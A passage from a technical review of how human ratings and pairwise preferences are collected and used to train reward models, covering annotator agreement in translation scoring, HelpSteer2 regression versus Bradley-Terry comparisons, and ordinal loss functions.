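Zouhar and colleagues tested the new method on translations from English into Japanese, with professional translators as annotators. The translations came from ten sources, one of them a human translator. Two sets of annotators scored the same material, and some translations appeared twice to check each annotator's consistency. The table gives the average gap, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same translation.

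| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Gap between two annotators | Gap for the same annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Annotators took 31% less time with three translations on screen than with one, and the gap between annotators fell by 15%. Zouhar and colleagues therefore recommend showing three.

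The saving in time is clear, but part of the gain in agreement may come from annotators using a narrower range of scores. With one translation on screen, the systems' average scores ran from 58.0 to 80.4. With three, they ran from 64.5 to 83.2, and their standard deviation was about 16% smaller. Annotators who score all the systems closer together will differ from each other by fewer points, even if they are no better at telling good translations from bad. A random part of the data reproduced the full ranking of systems about equally well in both setups, with a Kendall's tau of 0.802 for one translation and 0.813 for three.

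Translations shown together affected one another's scores, as range effects in psychology would predict. A translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was shown on the same screen, and 1.4 points lower in the worst condition. This effect is small compared with most differences between systems, and random grouping spreads it evenly.

### Reliable averages from unreliable scores

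WMT is the main evidence that absolute scoring can be made reliable, but its scores are reliable only after the organisers average them. A 20-point average gap between two annotators implies an error of about 18 points in each score, if the errors are normally distributed. Averaging over the 97 segments in this test would reduce the error to 1.8 points, if the errors are independent. That is precise enough to separate the best system from the worst, but not systems a point apart. The human translator came fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three at a time.

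The 2026 data support the idea that differences between annotators average out across a large campaign. *In the Blind* (2026), by a team that entered machine-made reference translations, analyses early releases of the human scores. It reports that the machine-made references scored 6.4 points below translations that people had written from scratch when the same annotator judged both, and 5.3 points below when it compared scores across annotators. For machine translations that people had corrected, the gaps were 5.1 and 6.2 points. Using the same annotator widened the first gap and narrowed the second, each by only about a point.

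Annotators also disagree about which errors to mark, so marking errors doesn't give them a shared basis for scoring. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared two people's marks in WMT's 2023 MQM data and reported an F1 (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of at most 0.51, with lower scores for minor errors than for major ones. Which errors get marked also depends on the annotators' skill. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tested a more demanding method, RATE, with highly skilled professional translators. They found 90% of the errors that WMT's ESA annotators had marked, but the ESA annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the translators found.

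This is tolerable in a contest that ranks ten systems and in regression training, because both average over many labels. But best-of-n depends on small differences between responses to one prompt, which aren't averaged over a whole test set. WMT's record is good evidence that absolute scores can rank systems, but much weaker evidence that they can rank two similar answers.

### Consistent with oneself, at odds with others

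Annotators agree with their own earlier scores much more closely than with other annotators' scores. Zouhar and colleagues ran a smaller trial of ESA with four sources, in which two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 15.9 points on average, and one annotator's repeated scores differed by 5.9.

Assuming normal distributions again, we can estimate from these two gaps that the noise in one score is about 5 points out of 100 and the lasting differences between raters are about 13. On a scale of 1 to 5, that is roughly 0.2 and 0.5. The lasting differences include both offsets and tastes that depend on the translation, and standardising can remove only the offsets. The noise estimate is probably too low, because annotators saw both copies of a translation while working on the same document and could go back and change their scores.

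Annotators keep disagreeing partly because a single score combines several qualities, which people weigh differently. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight annotators to rate how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale. Three people scored each of 90 pairs for overall similarity, then scored meaning and form separately. Overall similarity followed meaning closely (a correlation of 0.714 after controlling for form), but form also mattered (0.326 after controlling for meaning). An annotator who cares a lot about layout can therefore score the same pair identically every time and still disagree with one who cares only about content. Asking for separate scores makes this kind of disagreement visible, but developers still have to decide which weighting to train on.

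### What the remedies achieve and cost

Written anchors, which describe what each part of the scale means, take little effort to add. The older ESA guidelines gave four short ones, such as "Flawed: substantial issues" at 33%. The new version divides the scale into five bands and ties most of them to the work a translation would still need, from light proofreading to complete retranslation. Annotators can also choose only multiples of 5. In the small trial, these changes and a tutorial reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, while time per segment rose by 11%. The gap between one person's repeated scores hardly changed, from 5.9 to 5.5, as one would expect if anchors mainly help people agree on the scale. The stability of the system ranking was practically the same, at 0.964 before and 0.962 after, although Zouhar and colleagues claim it improved. They changed the guidelines,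 the tutorial and the scale together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

Anchors work less well when the rater has to imagine the range they refer to. Qiu and colleagues defined a score of 1 to mean that two answers were as different as answers to that question could be, so raters who imagine different extremes will use it differently. An anchor like "needs light proofreading" depends less on what the rater imagines.

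Training items appear to help less than one might hope. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that its roughly 200 annotators took an introductory course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. HelpSteer2 took most of its guidelines and screening from that project, yet its initial kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465. The later clarifications probably helped more, since they dealt with cases that annotators had disagreed about, but they were introduced alongside label selection, so the two effects can't be separated in the table. Training also takes a fixed amount of work per person. If all 1,000 HelpSteer2 annotators had taken a 35-response test, they would have rated 35,000 practice responses to produce about 64,000 retained sets of ratings.

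Standardising existing scores requires no further annotation, but it raised agreement only modestly among the students judging translations. It also needs enough scores from each person. HelpSteer2 would have had about 64 per annotator if the work was evenly spread. With the values used earlier, that is enough to estimate each annotator's offset to within about 0.14 points. However, a standardised score no longer refers to the written scale, so a developer can't use it to keep only responses that deserve a 4. Contrastive ESA avoids this problem by using anchors and averaging the raw scores.

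Repeated labels have the most predictable effect. If one rating has a reliability of 0.465, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.63 for an average of two, 0.72 for three and 0.81 for five. Each added rating requires another full round of labeling and improves reliability less than the one before. HelpSteer2 added two annotators only after a disagreement and so used an average of 3.41 annotators per sample, 32% fewer than if every sample had gone to five. The extra labels have to come from different people, because asking the same person again reduces only the smaller part of the error.

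Dropping outliers raises measured agreement the most, but its effect is the hardest to evaluate because much of the rise would appear even with random labels. It also requires more ratings. If HelpSteer2 kept three ratings per response and excluded half of everything it collected, each response in the final dataset took about six ratings, compared with one in the original HelpSteer. Filtering improves the data when it removes a careless annotator's work, but when careful annotators disagree about a task, removing it leaves out a case where people want different things. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreement is of this kind, and they set the limit at 2 points as a compromise. A reward model trained on the result learns mostly from cases that people found easy to agree on, and a validation set filtered in the same way doesn't measure how the model does on the others.

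## Reward models trained both ways on matched data

High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee a good reward model. To compare the two framings directly, researchers have to train one model of each kind on the same prompts and responses and see which scores new responses better. Few have done so, because most datasets contain either ratings or comparisons but not both.

### True scores as training targets

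An early comparison of the two losses appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the task's own reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behavior and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to assign a reward to each moment of a clip, using the Bradley-Terry loss on the clips' total rewards, and the agent learned to maximize the predicted reward.

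The researchers tested the effect of the loss by replacing the human raters with a program that had access to the true reward. In the standard version, the program picked whichever of two clips had earned more reward. In the other version, it gave a clip's true total reward, and the network was trained to predict this number with a squared error loss. Each robot task used 700 labels and each Atari game used 5,500.

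Training on comparisons worked much better than regression on the robot tasks. On the Atari games, the two methods often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better. Christiano and colleagues think regression did worse on the robot tasks because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose one clip earns 2 points and another earns 200, and the network is 10% off on both. The squared errors are 0.04 and 400, so training concentrates almost entirely on the second clip. On Atari, the researchers clipped the rewards so that the network effectively predicted only their sign, which removed the problem. They couldn't do this for the robots, where the relative size of rewards matters.

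This experiment doesn't test whether people score consistently, because a program gave all the scores. Those scores were perfect and contained more information than the program's comparisons, yet regression still did worse on the robot tasks. The explanation also doesn't apply well to ratings of text. On a scale of 1 to 5, a prediction within the scale can be off by at most 4 points, so no single response can dominate the loss as a 200-point clip can.

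Christiano and colleagues say they collected comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently, especially on the robot tasks. They give no measurements of this, but they did measure how useful human comparisons were relative to the program's perfect ones. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. On most Atari games, they were often about as useful as 40% fewer perfect labels. The researchers suggest human error, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labeling as possible reasons.

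They allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice therefore never falls below 5%, and the loss on one mistaken label never exceeds −log 0.05, or about 3. They also kept ties, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tie is smallest when the two clips have the same total reward, so Bradley-Terry training can learn from ties.

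### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley-Terry reward models using the ratings in HelpSteer2 and the preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference. They describe this as the first head-to-head comparison of the two on adequately matched data. They trained every model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench.

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks in four categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety tests refusals of unsafe requests, and Reasoning pairs correct answers in mathematics and code with incorrect ones. The overall score is the average of the four category accuracies.

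| Training method | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
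| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

Regression on helpfulness beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but scaled Bradley-Terry, which also uses how strongly annotators preferred a response, came within 0.3 points of regression. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of format and loss doesn't matter much as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels.

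The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. With this many tasks, each overall score has a standard error of about half a point, although part of that error cancels when two models are compared on the same tasks. Training adds more variation. Wang and colleagues removed 42 of their training prompts, about 0.4% of the total, because they partly overlapped with prompts in RewardBench. When they retrained the model that had scored 93.7, it scored 93.3, a change larger than the gap between regression and scaled Bradley-Terry.

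They also used RewardBench to choose the highest-scoring of four saved versions of the model from each training run, and reported that one. For the five-attribute model, they also searched for the attribute weights that gave the highest RewardBench score. Selecting results this way raises all the scores somewhat and could favor the methods whose results vary most.

### Two ways to use the strength of a preference

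Both modified losses use m, the strength of the annotators' preference, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With r_c and r_r as the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, they are

margin: −log σ(r_c − r_r − m)

scaled: −m · log σ(r_c − r_r)

The margin loss trains the model to leave a larger gap between the two rewards when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss is equivalent to including the pair m times in the training data.

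Suppose annotators consider one response much better, so m is 3, and the model scores it 1 point above the other. The plain loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. The margin loss is −log σ(1 − 3), or 2.13, because the gap is 2 points short of the margin. The scaled loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. The next table gives the losses on the same pair for other gaps. A negative gap means the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

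| Gap between the scores | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

Training pushes the scores apart harder when the loss falls more steeply as the gap grows. When the gap is 3, the slope of the margin loss is 0.50, half its slope when the gap is −3. The slopes of the scaled loss at the same gaps are 0.14 and 2.86, so it pushes a correctly ordered pair only a twentieth as hard as a badly reversed one. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss can therefore drive a model away from predictions that are already correct. They also expect the scaled loss to cope better with labeling errors, because annotators make more mistakes on slight preferences, and the scaled loss gives those the least weight.

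The scaled loss changes what the scores mean, because the gap between two responses' scores no longer predicts how many people would choose each one. Suppose three of four annotators slightly prefer response A and the fourth finds B much better. The plain loss is smallest when A scores log 3, or about 1.1, points above B. Under the scaled loss, the three slight preferences together weigh as much as the one strong preference, so the loss is smallest when A and B score the same.

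### How well matched the data were

The regression models trained on more data than the Bradley-Terry models. The filtering described earlier removed near-ties and tasks with wide disagreement, which left 6,766 preference pairs for the Bradley-Terry models. They went through these pairs once, because a second pass made them overfit. The regression models went through the full set of HelpSteer2 ratings twice, and that set covers about 50% more responses. Regression training therefore processed about three times as many responses and used 24 node-hours, compared with 8 for Bradley-Terry.

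Leaving out near-ties also removes the examples from which a Bradley-Terry model could learn that two responses deserve similar scores. Every remaining example trains the model to widen the gap between two scores. RewardBench wouldn't reveal much of the resulting damage, because each of its tasks has a winner.

Wang and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the labels. In two runs, they started from the regression model, which scored 93.0, and trained it further with the scaled loss. The model reached 93.7 when trained on annotators' direct preferences and 92.9 when trained on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, so the second stage improved it only with the direct preferences.

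However, that advantage depended on cleaning the preferences. When the researchers put back the tenth of tasks with wide disagreement, the score fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also used all the annotations instead of the three closest on each task, it fell to 92.3. Both results are slightly below what the derived pairs achieved, and the ratings behind those pairs had also been filtered. Removing disagreement therefore affected the score at least as much as the choice between ratings and preferences. RewardBench mostly avoids responses about which people really do disagree, so these results don't show that filtering helps on them.

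The order of training mattered too. A regression model that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.2, compared with 93.0 for regression alone. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley-Terry model's wide range of scores. If it gives −30 to a response that annotators rated 4, the squared error is 34², or 1,156, and the first updates undo much of the earlier training.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to read two responses together and name the better one, as some AI judges do. The best of these scored 90.0, below plain Bradley-Terry, so whatever makes comparison easier for people may not help a model. The researchers suspect that reading both responses makes the task harder because the model has to assess each one and then compare them within a single answer.

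### A much larger gap on smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the experiment on 40 smaller chat models, with 0.5 billion to 10.3 billion parameters. They used the same two datasets to compare the plain Bradley-Terry loss with regression on all five attributes. They combined the five predictions into one score using the weights that best predicted the preferences in a validation set, so the regression scores also benefited slightly from comparison data.

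Regression won on 37 of the 40 models, by an average of 13 points across all 40. The table groups their results by size.

| Parameters | Number of models | Average score, regression | Average score, Bradley-Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 | 5.2 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 | 16.9 |
| Over 6 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 | 16.3 |

Ahrabian and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the gap is much smaller for stronger models and might close at 70 billion parameters, in line with the earlier results. The gap was smallest among the smallest models, where regression also did badly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, their two examples of strong models, had gaps of 10.4 and 15.8 points. The largest model, Falcon3-10B-Instruct, had the widest gap, scoring 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley-Terry.

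They also conclude that regression depends less on the quality of the base model. But the regression scores varied more, from 53.9 to 88.1, compared with 54.5 to 76.1 for Bradley-Terry, because regression gained much more from a stronger base model.

The unused information explains only part of the gap. At 70 billion parameters, using the strength of preferences added 1.2 points, less than a tenth of the average gap here. The missing pairs could matter more. But even if all of regression's 20% error on the largest group came from having too little data, and error were inversely proportional to the amount of data, training on a third fewer pairs would raise the error to about 29%, still below the Bradley-Terry models' 36%.

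Ahrabian and colleagues note that they left out ties because Bradley-Terry can't model them with binary preferences. This limit comes from the binary labels, not the loss, since the half-vote method from 2017 would have let them include ties.

The Bradley-Terry models often failed even on very easy tasks. In the Chat category, where one response is clearly bad, all 40 regression models scored at least 84.6%, but five Bradley-Terry models scored below 60%, including Falcon3-7B-Instruct at 50.6%. Guessing would give 50%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 97.5% there after plain Bradley-Terry training on the same preferences, so the labels can't be the main problem. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry.

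One possible cause is the number of training updates. With 64 examples per update, one pass through 6,766 pairs gives about 106 updates, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 20. Two passes through the ratings give about 630 updates, if each response counts as one example. The smaller models may have needed more than 106 updates to adjust a new output layer, and a second pass through the same pairs could have caused overfitting. Training on a larger set of preferences would test this explanation.

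This study is therefore good evidence that regression is easier to get working with a small dataset and a small model, but it provides little evidence about whether ratings are more reliable than comparisons.

### Scores that only need the right order

Sun and Shen, who proposed training ordinary classifiers on preference data, base their argument on what they call order consistency. A reward model is order-consistent if it gives the better of any two responses the higher score:

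(r̂₁ − r̂₂) · (r₁ − r₂) > 0

Here r₁ and r₂ are the true qualities, and r̂₁ and r̂₂ are the model's scores. Such a model can stretch or compress the true scale in any way that preserves the order.

We can't observe true quality, so a model can only learn to agree with raters' choices. Sun and Shen assume that a rater picks the better response with a probability that rises from 50% towards 100% as the difference in quality grows. They prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels must order most responses correctly, especially when the difference in quality is large.

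The proof requires the model to agree with more than 85% of labels, which is rarely possible with human preferences. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If a share p of raters prefers the more popular response, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would then match at most about 84% of individual labels. The theorem therefore applies to unusually clean labels, such as averages over several raters, rather than to single human judgments.

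The classifier takes one response at a time and learns to predict whether that response won or lost its comparison. Developers use its log-odds as the reward. This works with any type of classifier, including decision trees, and the two responses don't have to stay paired during training.

Once the pairs are separated, though, a label no longer shows which opponent a response was compared with. If a response of quality 3 is always compared with responses of quality 2, it usually wins, and the classifier gives it a high score. The same response would get a low score if it were always compared with responses of quality 4. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the opponent by subtracting its score. The problem disappears if the opponents for each prompt are a random sample of responses from the same source, because a better response then wins more often.

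The classifier scores a single response, but its score, too, is relative rather than absolute. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so a typical response to a prompt wins about half the time and scores about 50%, whether the responses to that prompt are generally excellent or useless.

Sun and Shen compared the methods in 12,960 runs, covering every combination of six base language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of label noise, three types of reward model, four amounts of labeled data and five random seeds. They report that the classification-based reward models were statistically effective. Every method learned from comparisons, so the experiments test whether developers need the Bradley-Terry loss, not whether they should collect ratings.

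### Comparing answers to different questions

Sun and Shen also propose that raters compare responses to different prompts. These comparisons would link the prompts, which could give Bradley-Terry scores a common level.

Sun and Shen make the proposal for another reason, to improve the accuracy of the labels. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, and larger differences are easier to judge. In their model, the chance of a correct choice is σ(β · difference), where β measures the rater's skill. With β at 1 and a standard deviation in quality of 1 among responses to the same prompt, raters choose correctly 67.5% of the time. If the average quality of responses also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, comparing responses across prompts doubles the variance of the difference and raises accuracy to 72.5%.

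The calculation assumes that people compare answers to two different questions as well as they compare two answers to the same question, which may not be true. Someone deciding whether a poem is better than a tax calculation can't do it by looking for differences between the texts. They have to judge how well each one meets its own request, which is close to giving two absolute scores and has the same difficulties that comparison is supposed to avoid.

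### Results after further training

A reward model's benchmark score matters less than the quality of the language model it helps to train. Wang and colleagues compared reward models by using them in reinforcement learning, but the comparison wasn't matched. The language model trained with their best Bradley-Terry model had a win rate of 58.6% on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 49.3% for the one trained with an earlier regression model. That regression model was built on an older version of Llama and trained without the new preferences. It also scored lower on RewardBench, at 88.8 against 94.1.

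Wang and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison using direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They used the same training setup for direct preferences and for pairs derived from ratings.

| Training pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Derived from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
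| No further training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |

A version of GPT-4 judged all three tests. On AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, it compared each answer with another model's answer, and direct preferences did clearly better, though both methods made the model worse on Arena Hard. On MT-Bench, it rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the two methods did almost equally well. This resembles what Bansal and colleagues found in their best-of-n experiment, where each kind of reward model did better when judges used its own format. But MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, and the researchers also used it to choose which version of each model to keep, so the match may be a coincidence.

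These results favor collecting preferences directly over converting ratings into pairs, but they don't show how regression on the ratings would have done. The translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues did use reinforcement learning with both kinds of reward model, and regression did slightly better. The 2026 experiments by Lee and colleagues kept the labels fixed while changing the loss, but the labels came from existing reward models rather than people.

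Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for training reward models on preference pairs, and lists as one of its benefits that it avoids unreliable absolute scores from prompted models.

### What the scores can be used for

The two kinds of model performed similarly on RewardBench, but their scores fell in very different ranges. The regression models' predictions typically stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings, where 4 means perfectly helpful and 3 mostly helpful. The best Bradley-Terry model's scores on the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

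That model had started from the helpfulness regression model, whose scores were on the rating scale. One pass of Bradley-Terry training, followed by a step that increased the resulting weight change by about half, moved many scores far below zero. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so it did not keep them on the rating scale.

A single score from this model is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that a response with a score of −15 was equally likely to be the better or worse one in its pair. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, generally recommends evaluating such a model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effect on later training, rather than treating the raw score as an absolute measure.

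Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data, because only their scores work with a fixed threshold. For reinforcement learning they prefer Bradley-Terry models, because the most accurate model they trained was one, with regression a close second. Both kinds need about as much computing as generating a single token, while a model that writes out its reasons for a choice may need to generate hundreds.

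Reinforcement learning can work with rewards on an arbitrary scale if developers adjust for it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their predicted rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation because comparisons don't determine the level. Without rescaling, the same penalty for drifting from the starting model would have much less effect when rewards vary by 30 points than when they vary by 4.

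Developers should also choose a regression model's threshold by checking its predictions against held-out ratings. Wang and colleagues call their regression scores well calibrated because the scores stay within the range of the labels and each level has a meaning. But a predicted 3 may not mean the same thing for a poem as for a piece of code if annotators used the scale differently for the two. Squared error also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. If a model explains half the variance in the ratings, the standard deviation of its predictions is only about 71% of that of the ratings. A filter set well above the average would then keep fewer responses than annotators would have rated above the same threshold.

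Developers who have both kinds of label don't need to choose between the two models. The first stage of training the best Bradley-Terry model produces a regression model, so they can keep the regression model for filtering and use the Bradley-Terry model for reinforcement learning. In this project, the two stages together took about 32 node-hours.

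## Models that treat ratings as ordered categories

Regression with squared error assumes that adjacent ratings on a scale are equally far apart. Ordinal models use the order of the ratings without that assumption. Some learn the boundaries between ratings, and others predict the probability of each rating.

### What squared error does with a rating

Suppose every rater gives response A a 3, while half the raters give response B a 1 and the other half give it a 5. A regression model learns the average rating, so it predicts 3 for both, even though nobody gave B a 3. The remaining mean squared error is 0 for A and 4 for B, but the model's single output doesn't reflect that difference.

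Raters sometimes use mostly the ends of a scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to ask research questions, annotators graded questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of their ratings were a 1 or a 5. That figure covers many questions, so it doesn't show that annotators disagreed about the same ones. But a regression model trained on such data would predict a middle rating, which annotators rarely gave, for any question that could plausibly be a 1 or a 5.

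Unequal gaps between ratings can also change which response ranks higher. Suppose everyone gives response C a 4, while response D gets half 3s and half 5s. Both average 4. If going from 4 to 5 takes twice as much improvement as going from 3 to 4, the three ratings should be numbered 3, 4 and 6, and D ranks above C with an average of 4.5. If it takes half as much, they should be numbered 3, 4 and 4.5, and D ranks below C with an average of 3.75.

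### The ordinal threshold model

Statisticians have a standard model for data like this, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, adapt to reward models. It first gives each response a hidden quality score s, which can be any number. As in Thurstone's law, a rater's impression of the response is s plus random noise. On a scale of 1 to 5, four cut points, ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃ < ζ₄, divide the possible impressions into five intervals, and the rater gives the rating whose interval contains the impression. If the noise follows a logistic distribution,

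P(rating ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − s)

P(rating = k) = σ(ζ_k − s) − σ(ζ_{k−1} − s)

where ζ₀ is minus infinity and ζ₅ is plus infinity. Training minimises −log of the probability of the rating that the rater actually gave. It adjusts the cut points and the network that produces s at the same time.

Suppose the learned cut points are −2, −1, 1 and 3. The table gives the chance of each rating for three values of s.

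| Hidden score s | Rated 1 | Rated 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 11% | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 3% | 5% | 30% | 44% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 2% | 15% | 44% | 38% |

For a response with a score of 1.5, the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82, if a rater gives it a 4, and about 3.5 if a rater gives it a 1. The steps between ratings no longer have to be equal. In this example, the interval for a 2 is one unit wide, and those for a 3 and a 4 are each two units wide. A developer can also filter by probability, such as by keeping responses with at least a 60% chance of a 4 or a 5. The response with a score of 1.5 would pass because its chance is 62%.

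The threshold model still fits response B poorly, because B's ratings are split evenly between 1s and 5s. With these cut points, the loss for B is smallest when s is 0.5, where the model predicts that only about 15% of ratings will be a 1 or a 5. A single hidden score with one kind of noise can't put most of the probability at the two ends unless the middle intervals are very narrow.

### Learned cut points for graded preferences

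Afsharrad and colleagues apply the model to graded preferences between two responses instead of ratings of a single response. The hidden score becomes the difference between their reward scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), and the categories range from "much worse" through a tie to "much better". With three degrees of preference in each direction and a tie, there are seven categories and six cut points.

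Suppose the cut points are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. "Slightly better" covers gaps from 0.5 to 1.5, and "much better" covers gaps above 3. The next table compares the loss for these two labels with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, which is the same for both labels.

| Gap between the scores | Plain Bradley-Terry | Ordinal, "slightly better" | Ordinal, "much better" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 2.24 | 4.02 |
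| 1 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.24 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.13 |

For "much better", the ordinal loss equals the margin loss with a margin of 3, except that the margin is learned during training instead of set by the developer. For "slightly better", the ordinal loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is 1 and rises beyond that, so training pulls the scores closer together when they are too far apart. The plain, margin and scaled Bradley-Terry losses all keep falling as the gap widens.

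Afsharrad and colleagues also had to stop the scores from growing without limit. If every training pair falls in its correct interval, each doubling of all the scores and cut points lowers the loss. They therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut points.

They tested three versions. The symmetric version makes the cut points mirror each other around zero, and the asymmetric version learns all six cut points separately. The third, called all-threshold, adds a penalty for every cut point, which is large when the gap is on the wrong side of that cut point. A prediction several categories off therefore gets a larger total penalty than one just outside the right interval.

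### How much the learned cut points help

The researchers trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, where preferences range from −3 to 3. They compared their own losses with the margin loss, the scaled loss and a soft-label loss, which treats each degree of preference as a fixed probability, such as 75% for a milder preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proposes writing such a probability into the annotators' instructions, so that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a definite meaning but requires annotators to estimate a percentage.

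The table averages the results over the three language models and two datasets. RM-Bench is another benchmark that tests whether reward models rank responses correctly.

| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |

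The symmetric version did best on average, but it had the highest score in only 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. The other two ordinal versions did no better than the margin and scaled losses, so treating preferences as ordered categories isn't enough by itself to beat them. The asymmetric version could in principle account for a tendency to favour the second response, which HelpSteer2's annotators may have had. It still did worse than the symmetric version in 10 of the 12 comparisons, perhaps because it overfitted.

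Every run used the same random seed, so the results don't measure how much scores vary from run to run. A separate test by Afsharrad and colleagues gives some idea of this variation. They moved a share of the HelpSteer2 training labels one step up or down at random. With 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels selected, the symmetric version scored 84.3, 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6 on RewardBench. The model trained on the most altered labels scored highest, so much of this spread is probably chance. The spread is as large as most of the differences between losses.

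With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, the symmetric version misranked 282 pairs on RewardBench, compared with 433 for plain Bradley-Terry. The average score gap on misranked pairs also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining errors are on ambiguous pairs. But the penalty on the cut points also keeps scores small, so part of the fall may reflect a narrower scale. Dividing the average gap on each model's misranked pairs by its typical score gap would separate the two explanations.

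The ordinal model also predicts how strong a preference is. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it chose the exact category 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. For comparison, the researchers froze the models trained with the other losses and fitted cut points to their scores. The best of these chose the exact category 16.1% of the time and came within one step 48.7% of the time.

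This comparison put the other losses at a disadvantage because the researchers fitted the cut points on the same pairs that the models had been trained on five times. An overfitted model produces much wider gaps on those pairs than on new ones, so the cut points are wrong for new pairs. The scaled model's exact matches fell from 27.2% on training pairs to 10.9% on test pairs, below the 14.3% expected from guessing evenly among seven categories. Fitting the cut points on held-out pairs would make the comparison fairer.

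### Predicting a distribution over nine ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The method prompts a language model to grade the response, ending the prompt just before the score. It then takes the model's next-token probabilities for the digits 1 to 9, which requires no new output layer, and rescales them to sum to 1. The reward is the average rating under this distribution.

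The training data are ordinary preference pairs. If p_c(i) and p_r(i) are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected responses deserve a rating of i, the model's probability for the rater's choice is

P(chosen beats rejected) = Σ_i p_c(i) · [p_r(1) + … + p_r(i − 1)]

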